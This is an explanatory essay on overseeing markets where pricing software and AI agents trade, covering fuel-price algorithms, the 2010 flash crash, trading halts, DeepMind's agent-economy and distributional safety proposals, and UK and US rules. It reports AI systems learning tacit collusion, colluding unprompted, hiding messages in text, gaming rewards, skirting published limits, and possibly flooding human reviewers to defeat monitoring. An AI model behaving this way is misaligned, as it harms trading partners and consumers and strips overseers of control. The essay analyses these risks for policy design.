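The rise did not begin until about a year after both stations had adopted the software. Learning algorithms in simulations also take a long time to settle on high prices, so Assad and colleagues suggest that the software was learning not to compete. Once both stations had adopted it, each became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting its own price, but no more likely to follow a rival's price increase.

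Cutting a price is unprofitable if rivals match the cut quickly enough. Suppose two fuel stations each sell 200 litres an hour at a margin of 8 cents a litre, earning €16 an hour. If one cuts its price by a cent, it sells 300 litres and earns €21 an hour until its rival matches the cut. Each then sells 200 litres and earns €14 an hour. Over a 14-hour day, the first station earns €14 more than it would have without the cut if its rival takes six hours to respond, but about €27 less if its rival takes five minutes.

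The evidence has gaps, since the researchers inferred adoption from behaviour. A trade magazine listed one supplier they name, a2i Systems, as selling in Germany from the summer of 2017, but the company told them it had never been active there. They know of no direct evidence that any brand or software firm broke competition law. A brand might also have changed its pricing policy when it bought the software, but a general policy of charging more should have raised margins at stations without competitors too, and those margins did not rise.

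The German authority sees every price almost immediately, which few regulators can do. But it has no general power to order a station to charge less, and in most countries firms can legally keep prices high as long as they do not communicate with each other. The reporting rule may even help them do so, because software can track a rival's prices as easily as a driver can.

### Shared pricing software in court

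Clark and Ershov note that nobody knows whether neighbouring German petrol stations used the same software. A supplier that serves rivals can pool their private data and help them coordinate prices. RealPage, an American company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Tenants filed more than 20 lawsuits against it in 2022 and 2023, and the Justice Department sued it in 2024.

Under a settlement the department proposed in November 2025, RealPage's software may use other landlords' private data to recommend rents only if the data are at least a year old. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and paid no fine. New York State had banned landlords from setting rents through such software a month earlier. These measures restrict how the software coordinates landlords but do not limit the rent itself, so officials do not have to work out what a competitive rent would be.

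Courts have been more lenient when a case does not depend on pooled data. In August 2025, a federal appeals court rejected a claim that hotels on the Las Vegas Strip had restrained competition by each licensing the same pricing software. Rules about private data would not cover two German gas stations that used separate programs to read each other's public prices. For such cases, Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could test pricing software in simulated markets before firms use it, or forbid certain rules in its code, such as those that punish a rival's price cuts.

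### The flash crash

Stock market regulators want prices to move in an orderly way, whatever level they reach. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account by two American regulators, the SEC and the CFTC.

At 2.32 p.m. in New York, a fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth $4.1 billion, that tracked an index of large American companies. Its program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and resells within seconds or minutes, bought many of the contracts at first. But these firms avoid holding much for long, and their net holdings, combined with those of slower traders of the same kind, never exceeded 6,000 contracts.

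They were soon selling largely to one another. In one period of about 15 seconds, according to the official report quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The fund company's program counted these trades the same way as real demand. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would try to sell about 900 in the next, and if those same contracts changed hands three times, it would try to sell about 2,700. It could therefore sell faster just as genuine buyers were disappearing.

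By 2.45 p.m., buy orders had fallen to less than 1 per cent of their morning level. The exchange's computer then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Traders could still place orders, and an auction set the price at which trading resumed. The price steadied and began to recover. Many individual shares and funds had no such protection, and more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from those a few minutes earlier.

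Kirilenko and colleagues found that the link between high-frequency traders' trades and price changes was the same during the crash as in the three days before it. An overseer who had tested the traders' programs on earlier days might have found nothing alarming, because the danger came from how the programs interacted with a very large seller.

Even complete trading records did not quickly settle what caused the flash crash of May 2010. In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in London, with placing large orders that he intended to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty the next year, but economists still disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.

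### How trading halts have performed

After the crash, regulators introduced price bands for individual American shares. If a price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. Separate rules, dating from 1988, stop the whole market. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the index falls 7 per cent in a day, for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13 per cent, and for the rest of the day if it reaches 20 per cent.

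The price bands worked poorly on 24 August 2015. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that the New York Stock Exchange's own safeguards delayed the start of its trading in nearly half the shares held by exchange-traded funds. Traders then had trouble judging what the funds were worth, and fund prices fell through their bands. Exchanges halted trading 1,278 times that day, including more than 1,000 times in funds and similar products, according to Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca rules partly responsible for August ETF rout, SEC says*. The fund industry body ICI noted that some halts came within a minute after trading opened or reopened.

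The late openings were only part of the problem, because the price of a fund that held Nasdaq shares also swung wildly. In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, Gerig and Murphy attribute the halts to a surge in trading as other traders withdrew their offers. Still, one exchange's safeguard had helped trigger another in a different part of the market.

Market-wide halts have a better record. Four occurred in March 2020, as the Covid pandemic spread. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that they had calmed trading without doing harm. The group consisted of exchanges and a financial industry regulator, with advisers from large trading and investment firms, so it was partly judging its own rules. On three of the four days, the index closed down by more than the 7 per cent that had triggered the halt.

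Two other studies are also fairly favourable. *Circuit Breakers and Market Quality* found that selling pressure eased after the halts, and that traders had not rushed to sell beforehand for fear of being locked in. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices became more volatile just after reopening, but that buyers returned to the hardest-hit shares. All three studies rely on the same four halts, over ten days when the Federal Reserve was also intervening heavily.

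South Korea has far more experience with trading halts. Its exchange first pauses program trading, a measure called a sidecar, and then halts the whole market if the index falls by 8 per cent. It used sidecars on its main index 43 times in 2026 by late July, compared with 26 times during the 2008 financial crisis. *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (Lee, 2026) reports that prices often kept falling until a full halt. On 28 July, for example, the exchange used a sidecar in early trading and had to halt the market later that morning (Xinhua, *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs*, 2026).

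The tenth full halt of the year came on 6 November. The Korea Herald's *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) attributes the sell-off to fears that the American midterm elections would slow the building of AI data centres. A halt can stop programs from pushing prices down for no good reason, as happened in 2010, but it can do little when investors have changed their minds about what companies are worth. The number of halts is therefore a poor measure of whether they work.

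### Four overseers compared

| Market | Goal | What the overseer sees | What it can change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | meet demand at the lowest cost | offers, meters and line loads | each station's output and every price | works well from day to day |
| Search advertising | the platform's revenue | every bid | the auction rules, and often the bidding software | works well for the platform |
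| German petrol | competitive prices | every price within a minute | very little unless firms break the law | margins rose |
| Shares | orderly trading | orders and trades | when trading stops and restarts | slows some crashes but does not prevent them |

Judging by the table, steering seems to work best when the goal is narrow and measurable and the overseer controls the marketplace. Grid operators meet all these conditions and have the best public record. The German authority can measure prices but does not control the marketplace, and it could not stop margins from rising. In August 2015, control of share trading was split between exchanges with different rules, and their safeguards conflicted.

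The advertising auctions also fit the pattern, but they show that the pattern describes how well an overseer can steer, whatever its goal. The platform meets every condition better than any public body does, and advertisers may pay more as a result.

The hypothesis does not predict every failure. California's grid operator ran a central market in 2000, yet traders at the energy company Enron scheduled power in circles and collected payments for relieving congestion they had not relieved. In 2013, the bank JPMorgan agreed to pay $410 million over claims that its traders had used misleading offers to draw excessive payments from grid operators in California and the Midwest. The operators could meter how much power each station produced, but they could not tell from this why its owner had made a particular offer. Operators have to keep revising their rules as traders find new gaps in them.

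Control of the share market let China's regulator make a serious mistake across the whole market at once in January 2016. It introduced a rule that stopped all trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 5 per cent and for the rest of the day after a fall of 7 per cent. The two limits were so close together that investors had good reason to sell before the market closed. Trading ended early on two of the first four days, and the regulator then suspended the rule.

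A narrow goal can also leave out what matters most. In February 2021, a winter storm in Texas froze power stations and gas supplies, and the grid operator had to cut off power to millions of homes. More than 200 people died. The regulator held the wholesale price at its limit of $9,000 per megawatt-hour for days, but frozen stations could not run at any price. The market worked well for choosing among stations that could run, but it had not given station owners enough reason to prepare for the cold.

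Other overseers have succeeded without controlling any exchange. From 1995, the United States required large coal-fired power stations to hold a permit for each ton of sulphur dioxide they emitted, and let firms trade the permits wherever they liked. The government fixed the number of permits, required monitors on the chimneys and fined any firm that emitted too much. By 2007, emissions from power stations were about 40 per cent lower than in 1990, at a much lower cost than most forecasts. (Cheaper transport for low-sulphur coal helped as well.)

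Controlling the place of exchange therefore seems to be only one way to oversee a market. More generally, the overseer needs a point that traders cannot avoid and where it can measure what it cares about, such as a grid connection or a chimney. For the city that charges lorries, that point is the road. Even if the joinery's agent and the haulier's agent make their deal in private messages, the city can charge the lorry when it arrives. An overseer that wanted the two agents to bargain honestly would have no such physical point to watch and would need access to the messages.

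## Designs and rules for oversight

AI agents can make deals anywhere they can exchange messages, so there is no built-in point at which to control their trade. Some researchers have therefore proposed creating one, usually a marketplace that agents would have to enter to trade. *Virtual Agent Economies*, the September 2025 paper by Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, contains the most detailed proposal and also suggests an auction with equal budgets. The rules that regulators enforce are more modest and mostly apply existing law to firms that use AI agents.

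### Planned and unplanned agent economies

Tomašev and colleagues use the term sandbox economy for a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade with one another. They classify these economies by whether somebody designed them and by how permeable they are, meaning how easily trouble can spread between them and the human economy. A regulator's test market with play money would be planned and sealed. If thousands of firms let their agents spend real money, as the joinery in Leeds did, the result is unplanned and fully permeable, which makes it just the ordinary economy with AI agents in it. Tomašev and colleagues expect this outcome unless somebody intervenes.

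Suppose lorries are scarce and the buyers' agents outbid one another until a £180 trip costs £2,000. If the agents' market is sealed off from the real economy, nobody loses money, but no doors are delivered to Bristol either. If the market is fully permeable, dozens of firms may have overspent before anyone checks. Tomašev and colleagues want a market between these extremes, with controls on what passes in or out.

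No single firm can bring this about, because each gains by letting its own agent trade freely, whatever the others do. The design therefore needs an overseer who can already keep agents out of uncontrolled markets, by law or by controlling something the agents need, such as the payment system.

### A currency for agents

Agents could trade in their own currency, which owners would exchange for pounds under supervision. If the joinery converts £500 a month into credits, its agent can lose no more than £500, however bad the market gets. A prepaid card would limit one firm's losses in the same way. To protect the wider economy, the overseer would also have to limit how fast all owners can convert credits back, so that a panic among agents does not cause a rush for pounds.

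But hauliers buy diesel in pounds. A haulier that has to wait a month to convert its credits into pounds will charge more credits or borrow from a bank in the meantime. If many hauliers borrow against their credits and the credits then lose value, the banks lose money and the trouble still spreads to the human economy.

### Paying agents to pursue a public goal

The economist Mariana Mazzucato argues that governments should organise public and private work around ambitious goals, as the United States did to send people to the Moon. Tomašev and colleagues apply this idea to AI agents. In their "mission economy", a democratic process chooses a goal, somebody divides it into tasks whose results software can check, and agents earn a special currency for completing them. Payment also passes back to agents whose earlier work contributed, so an agent that supplied traffic data gets a share of what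 a haulier's agent earned with it.

Suppose the city made cleaner air its mission and paid 50 credits for each lorry trip an agent kept out of the centre. The haulier's agent might save a trip by combining the doors with another firm's load. It might also claim payment for cancelling a trip that nobody had planned. A camera can't count the lorries that stay away, but it can count those that arrive, so the £50 charge avoids this problem.

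Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that mission policy has yet to produce results in many areas, and they report five criticisms of it by Kirchherr and colleagues:

- Missions reduce complicated problems to simple targets.
- They rely on direction from the top, although governments make mistakes and have ties to private interests.
- They involve too narrow a range of people, and undervalue voluntary groups and local initiatives.
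- They favour particular solutions, and so particular firms.
- Progress on one mission can set back another, as when environmental measures slow growth in poor countries.

In response, Tomašev and colleagues recommend rewarding outcomes without favouring any industry or method. This would help with the fourth criticism but is hard to do. Air quality depends on thousands of lorries and on the weather, so no haulier can show how much its trips changed it. The city would have to pay for something it could count, such as electric vans, and would then be choosing the method again. Dividing the mission into smaller paid tasks would bring the city closer to planning.

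Tomašev and colleagues suggest that AI agents may be easier to coordinate than people because their motives are simpler and more predictable. They also warn that agents may collect a reward without doing what it was meant to encourage, as the model in Google's training run did.

### Checking who is trading

A verifiable credential is a digital certificate that can't be altered undetected. A marketplace might sign one stating that a haulier has completed 400 deliveries. The haulier's agent would store it and show it to the joinery's agent, which could check the signature instantly. However, the certificate is only as reliable as its issuer, and a marketplace that earns fees from hauliers has a reason to overstate their records.

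A related technique, the zero-knowledge proof, lets an agent prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The joinery's agent could prove that it can afford £180 while keeping its £300 limit secret. An overseer could use such proofs to confirm certain facts without collecting records that might leak.

Credentials could also limit false identities. For payments meant for people, such as a basic income in a local currency, Tomašev and colleagues suggest proof of personhood, which shows that each account belongs to a different person. BrightID does this by having people vouch for others they know, and Worldcoin does it by scanning the iris. Such proof would make it harder for one user to collect ten budgets, though people could still sell or lend their credentials. It would not suit trade between firms, where a haulier might need ten agents for ten depots. In that case, it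 makes more sense to link each agent to a legal owner who is responsible for all the agents it owns.

### Defences in layers

Three months later, in *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) proposed using the marketplace as a safety measure. Most safety researchers assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, will arrive as a single system. Tomašev and colleagues argue that it could instead emerge from a network of individually limited agents with complementary skills, which they call a patchwork AGI. Developers who tested each agent separately might not notice it.

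The paper proposes four layers of defence: the rules of the marketplace, minimum standards for each agent, continuous monitoring, and law and insurance. If each layer missed one dangerous event in ten and the misses were unrelated, all four would miss only one in 10,000. If the same AI model did the checking in every layer, one blind spot could defeat all four, and together they could miss as many as one in ten. Tomašev and colleagues accept that the argument depends on the failures being largely unrelated.

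Several marketplace rules use prices. An agent that fills a shared database with near-duplicates makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone, so it would pay a fee that rises with how much of its material the database already holds. A small tax on messages would discourage agents from sending one another too many. At 1p a message, it would add about 5p to the joinery's deal but £10,000 to the cost of sending a million trial offers. Agents would also deposit a bond before risky work and lose it if they behaved maliciously or negligently.

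Careful agents might still lose business, since safety checks take time and computing power. The paper therefore recommends safety certificates, so that buyers can recognise careful agents and pay more for them.

People could not watch such a market directly. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, AI overseers flag suspicious activity and only the hardest cases reach human experts. Suppose agents make a million deals an hour, the AI overseers flag one in 1,000, and automated systems settle 99 per cent of those. People would then have ten cases an hour to review. If agents deliberately made a tenth of all deals look suspicious, people would have 1,000. The later paper warns that a capable system might try to overwhelm human reviewers in this way.

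It also warns that somebody could capture the central registry and the monitoring system and use them as weapons. Advertising platforms already show how well a marketplace's owner can steer it for profit. Most of these measures are untried. *Virtual Agent Economies* recommends supervised pilots on small problems, such as running a university's power supply or sharing water in a farming district.

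### A tax or a cap

An overseer who wants agents to send fewer messages could cap the number instead of taxing each one. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Weitzman worked out which is better. If the overseer knows all the costs and benefits, the two are equivalent, because for any cap there is a tax with the same result. Weitzman added that finding the right tax takes exactly the same information as finding the right cap. He was sceptical of economists' general preference for prices, and observed that private firms hardly ever use them to allocate resources internally.

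The two differ when the overseer is wrong about costs. Suppose a freight-booking platform slows down when agents send too many requests, so its overseer wants them to send fewer. The agents' owners lose some good deals with each cut, and each further million requests an hour they give up costs them £2,000 more than the million before. The overseer's estimate of the cost of cutting each million is equally likely to be £2,000 too high or £2,000 too low.

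Agents under a cap make the planned cut whatever it costs, while agents under a tax keep cutting until paying the tax would be cheaper than cutting further. If cuts cost £2,000 more than expected, taxed agents cut a million fewer requests than planned, and if cuts cost £2,000 less, they cut a million more. If every million cut were equally valuable to the platform, this flexibility would be worth £1,000 an hour in either case.

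The first cuts usually help most. If each further million cut is worth £1,000 less than the one before, missing the planned amount by a million loses £500, and the tax is still £500 better than the cap. If each is worth £6,000 less, the same miss loses £3,000, and the cap is £2,000 better.

Weitzman's formula gives the same answers:

advantage of a tax = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²)

Here σ² is the variance of the error about costs, C″ is the slope of marginal cost, and B″ is the slope of marginal benefit. In thousands of pounds and millions of requests, σ² is 2² = 4 and C″ is 2. The formula gives +0.5 when B″ is −1 and −2 when B″ is −6. Greater uncertainty about costs makes the choice matter more but does not change which option is better. The formula is an approximation, and *Price vs Quantity* (Bourany, 2023) sets out the straight-line cost and benefit curves behind it.

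Cutting requests has a steep benefit when the harm rises steeply with their number. A tax is probably better if the platform merely gets slower as traffic grows, but if it fails above 50 million requests an hour, the overseer should set a cap safely below that. Weitzman's own example is a rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Ordering airlines to supply them would be wasteful, but offering a price might bring too few. Air pollution in a city is usually more like the platform that slows down, because each extra lorry does about as much harm as the last.

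AI agents may strengthen the case for caps. An agent that can easily move its requests elsewhere responds strongly even to a small mistake in the tax. If this ease of switching lowered C″ from 2 to 0.5, agents would miss the planned amount by four million requests instead of one million. With a B″ of −1, the tax would go from £500 better than the cap to £4,000 worse.

But the choice between a tax and a limit matters only until the overseer can correct its mistake. If a platform could adjust its tax every second and agents responded at once, it would have little reason to prefer either. A platform could also combine the two by charging a low fee up to a limit and a very high one beyond it.

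*Prices versus quantities across jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) extends the result to neighbouring authorities whose pollution affects one another. Each authority should still compare its own two slopes if their uncertainties are independent. The uncertainties might not be independent if most agents used the same AI model, because a mistake about how agents respond in one city would probably be repeated in the next.

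### Two readings of Hayek

In *What Hayek Can Teach Us About AI Safety* (City Journal, September 2026), the policy analyst Adam Thierer uses Hayek to argue against central control of AI. He opposes measures such as pauses in development, compulsory off switches, public stakes in AI companies, and an agency that would license AI as governments license drugs. He compares supporters of these measures to the planners of the calculation debate, who treated society as a mathematical problem. He argues that nobody can compute what it means for AI to be aligned with human values, and that officials who claim to know will use the claim to take political control. He also asks whose values they would impose and by what authority.

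Hayek's own work, however, also supports oversight through general rules. In *The Road to Serfdom*, he wanted governments to act through "rules fixed and announced beforehand", and compared such rules to the Highway Code, which governs how people drive but not where they go. A law requiring firms to honour the deals their agents make would be such a rule. Officials could enforce it without knowing what anyone wanted to buy. It would also be consistent with the limits on working hours and bans on poisons that Hayek accepted.

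On this reading, Thierer's argument is strong against an agency that weighs the benefits and dangers of each new model, because the agency would need knowledge scattered among the model's future users. The argument is much weaker against general rules of conduct. His question about values is a good one, but it remains if AI is left unregulated, because somebody still trains each agent and writes its instructions, and those choices affect people who never agreed to them.

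A supporter of general rules should also object to part of Tomašev and colleagues' design. They expect agents to stay just below any published limit, so they want monitors to use hidden, changing limits. A haulier then could not know beforehand whether its agent was breaking a rule. Random inspections would be a better compromise. The overseer could publish the rule, the penalty and the chance of an inspection, and keep secret only whom it would inspect next.

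### Agents that the overseer cannot understand

*Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026), presented at the August 2026 meeting of central bankers in Jackson Hole, considers what would happen if overseers could not understand AI agents at all. Economists have long studied asymmetric information, where one side knows something the other does not. The haulier knew that its lorry was half empty and the joinery did not, but the joinery would have understood at once if told. Brunnermeier is concerned with "asymmetric understanding", where an AI agent may act on patterns for which people have no concepts, so that it could not explain its decision to them even if it disclosed everything. Agents, meanwhile, can learn how people think and respond.

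In this scenario, prices become harder to interpret. Hayek's users of tin did not need to know why its price had risen, but they assumed that tin was scarcer. That assumption would be less reliable if agents were bidding for reasons nobody could understand. Central banks would also be at a disadvantage, because the agents could predict the banks better than the banks could predict the agents.

Brunnermeier recommends separating markets so that people can still trade if the AI agents' market fails. He also recommends replacing finely tuned rules with simple, strict ones. He calls circuit breakers and kill switches "partly an illusion". He thinks central banks could no longer keep traders guessing with vague statements, because agents would see through them. In his view, only truly random decisions would remain unpredictable.

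The city's charge shows why simple rules are attractive. If the city replaced its flat £50 with a schedule based on weight, cargo, time of day and distance, agents could try thousands of combinations to find the cheapest, while the officials who wrote the schedule might not see how its parts interacted. A flat charge leaves almost nothing to exploit, but it also gives hauliers no reason to buy electric lorries. A single price would be very expensive in electricity markets, where prices differ from place to place for physical reasons.

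The human fallback would also take work to maintain. If the joinery had not phoned a haulier in five years, it might not know whom to call when the agents' market closed.

Brunnermeier calls his policy ideas speculative and expects the benefits of AI in finance to outweigh the risks. According to CFi.CN's *AI或迫使央行举办人机双发布会应对操纵风险* (2026), a Chinese news brief, central bankers at the meeting found the discussion useful for thinking about the long run but were more concerned for now with productivity, jobs and how markets work day to day. Even in the extreme scenario, an overseer could learn something by testing copies of an agent, because testing doesn't require understanding the agent's concepts.

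### British regulators and personal agents

Four British regulators coordinate their work on AI agents through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF): the CMA (competition and consumer protection), the FCA (finance), the ICO (personal data) and Ofcom (communications). A DRCF paper in March 2026 described agents fixing prices, stealing credentials and hiding messages in ordinary text, all in simulated conditions, according to Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026). In April, the forum said such systems were blurring liability, consent and users' control. MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026) adds that firms had asked for rules based on outcomes and on how much autonomy an agent has.

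*Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), the four regulators' joint statement of 30 October, sets out how existing law applies to personal AI agents and how the regulators will work together. On 16 November, the DRCF (2026) wrote to ministers about what it expects of firms launching these products. In a passage of the letter quoted in Loosemore's *Latest Agentic Score* (2026), the DRCF complains that firms' engagement with regulators "has not been consistently early or open".

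The UK launch of Meta's personal agent, Muse, on 24 November was an early test of oversight. The CMA (2026) said that suppliers must explain an agent's risks and limitations, let customers easily control what it can do, and avoid surprises about who is responsible when something goes wrong. Meta had told the CMA of its plans several weeks earlier, and made its terms fairer after the two had talked. The CMA could do this under ordinary consumer law, without understanding how Muse works internally.

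Finance has stricter rules, and in July the FCA called for tougher ones as banks began to offer AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026). In November the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which covers technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) explains that a technology company may need to follow financial regulation if its agents arrange loans, make payments or invest for consumers. O'Hanlon's *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (2026) reports that the regulator also wants agents to have clear limits and has given firms examples of good and poor practice.

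These measures mainly protect the person an agent works for. A joinery that fully understood and controlled its agent could still have it send every lorry through the city centre. British authorities have to rely on other laws, such as those on pollution and competition, to address harm to outsiders.

### American laws and bills

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every US state except New York has adopted, allows two programs to form a contract even if no person reviews it. In those states, the joinery could not escape a bad deal merely because nobody had read it.

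State legislators have proposed more than 1,800 AI bills, according to City Journal, but only some concern markets. California has two relevant laws, both in force since January 2026. One forbids firms from using shared pricing software as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or from coercing others into adopting the prices it recommends. The other prevents a developer or user of AI from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill in Congress in 2024 and again in 2025 that would let courts presume an illegal agreement in some cases where rivals set prices with software that uses competitors' private data.

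### When purchasing agents collude

Buyers, like sellers, can collude. Suppose haulage from Leeds to Bristol would normally cost £180, but the AI agents of several joineries agree to pay no more than £120. Hauliers with costs of £90 earn £60 less per trip. Those with costs of £130 stop running, although their trips are worth more than they cost. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1948 that such agreements are illegal, in a case about sugar refiners who had fixed the prices they paid beet growers.

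If the joineries' agents messaged each other and agreed on £120, competition law would probably treat this as an agreement between the firms. In the DRCF's *Maximising Consumer Interests in AI*, Karen Croxson of the CMA says businesses remain responsible for what their AI agents say and do.

Liability is less clear if an outside company runs the agent. In 2016, the European Union's highest court considered a similar question about a human adviser, who was helping a Latvian food supplier bid for a public contract and, without telling the supplier, used its bid to write the bids of two rivals. The court held that a firm is liable in such a case only if it directed the adviser, knew of the scheme and meant to contribute, or could reasonably have foreseen the collusion and accepted the risk. Several experiments have now shown AI agents colluding without being instructed to, so firms will find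 it harder to say that they could not have foreseen it.

The largest gap concerns agents that never communicate. Each might stop bidding above £120 after learning from past prices that the others will just match a higher bid. This harms hauliers as much as an agreement would, but in most countries it is legal. Legislators could make firms pay for the harm regardless of intent, but a court would then have to estimate what hauliers would have earned under competition.

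*Virtual Agent Economies* suggests holding a group of agents liable as a single body, as the law does with a company. But unlike a company, a group of agents that traded together for one afternoon may have no assets. The bonds from the later paper would help. If the joineries gained £60 on each of 200 loads, £12,000 in all, and an overseer detected a quarter of such schemes, the bonds would have to total at least £48,000 to make collusion unprofitable.

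### Which tasks the measures address

Any overseer has to know the relevant facts, compute an answer, motivate the agents and choose a goal. The designs and rules for oversight differ in which of these tasks they make easier.

| Measure | Task it mainly addresses | What the overseer still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials and logs | knowing | a way to predict behaviour in new situations |
| Simple rules | knowing and computing | a goal that a blunt rule can serve |
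| AI overseers | computing | a check on the AI overseers |
| Taxes on messages | motivating | an estimate of the harm |
| Caps on messages | motivating | an estimate of what the blocked messages are worth |
| Bonds and liability | motivating | proof of who caused the harm |
| Mission payments | motivating | a fair way to choose the mission and measure each agent's contribution |
| Separate currencies and markets | none directly; they limit the damage from mistakes | a way to keep agents inside |

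Four of the eight measures concern motives, and none provides a way to choose a goal. A mission economy comes closest, but Tomašev and colleagues assume that a democratic process has already chosen the mission. The British regulators take their goals from Parliament, which gave them separate duties for competition, finance, personal data and communications.

Some choices fall outside all four. Loosemore points out that no senior figure in the British government has said how AI agents should use public services on citizens' behalf, and he fears that technology companies will decide this by default. If agents could write a planning objection for pennies, for example, a council might receive 10,000 objections to a single house. The council could charge for objections, cap them or have software read them, but it would first have to decide what they are for.
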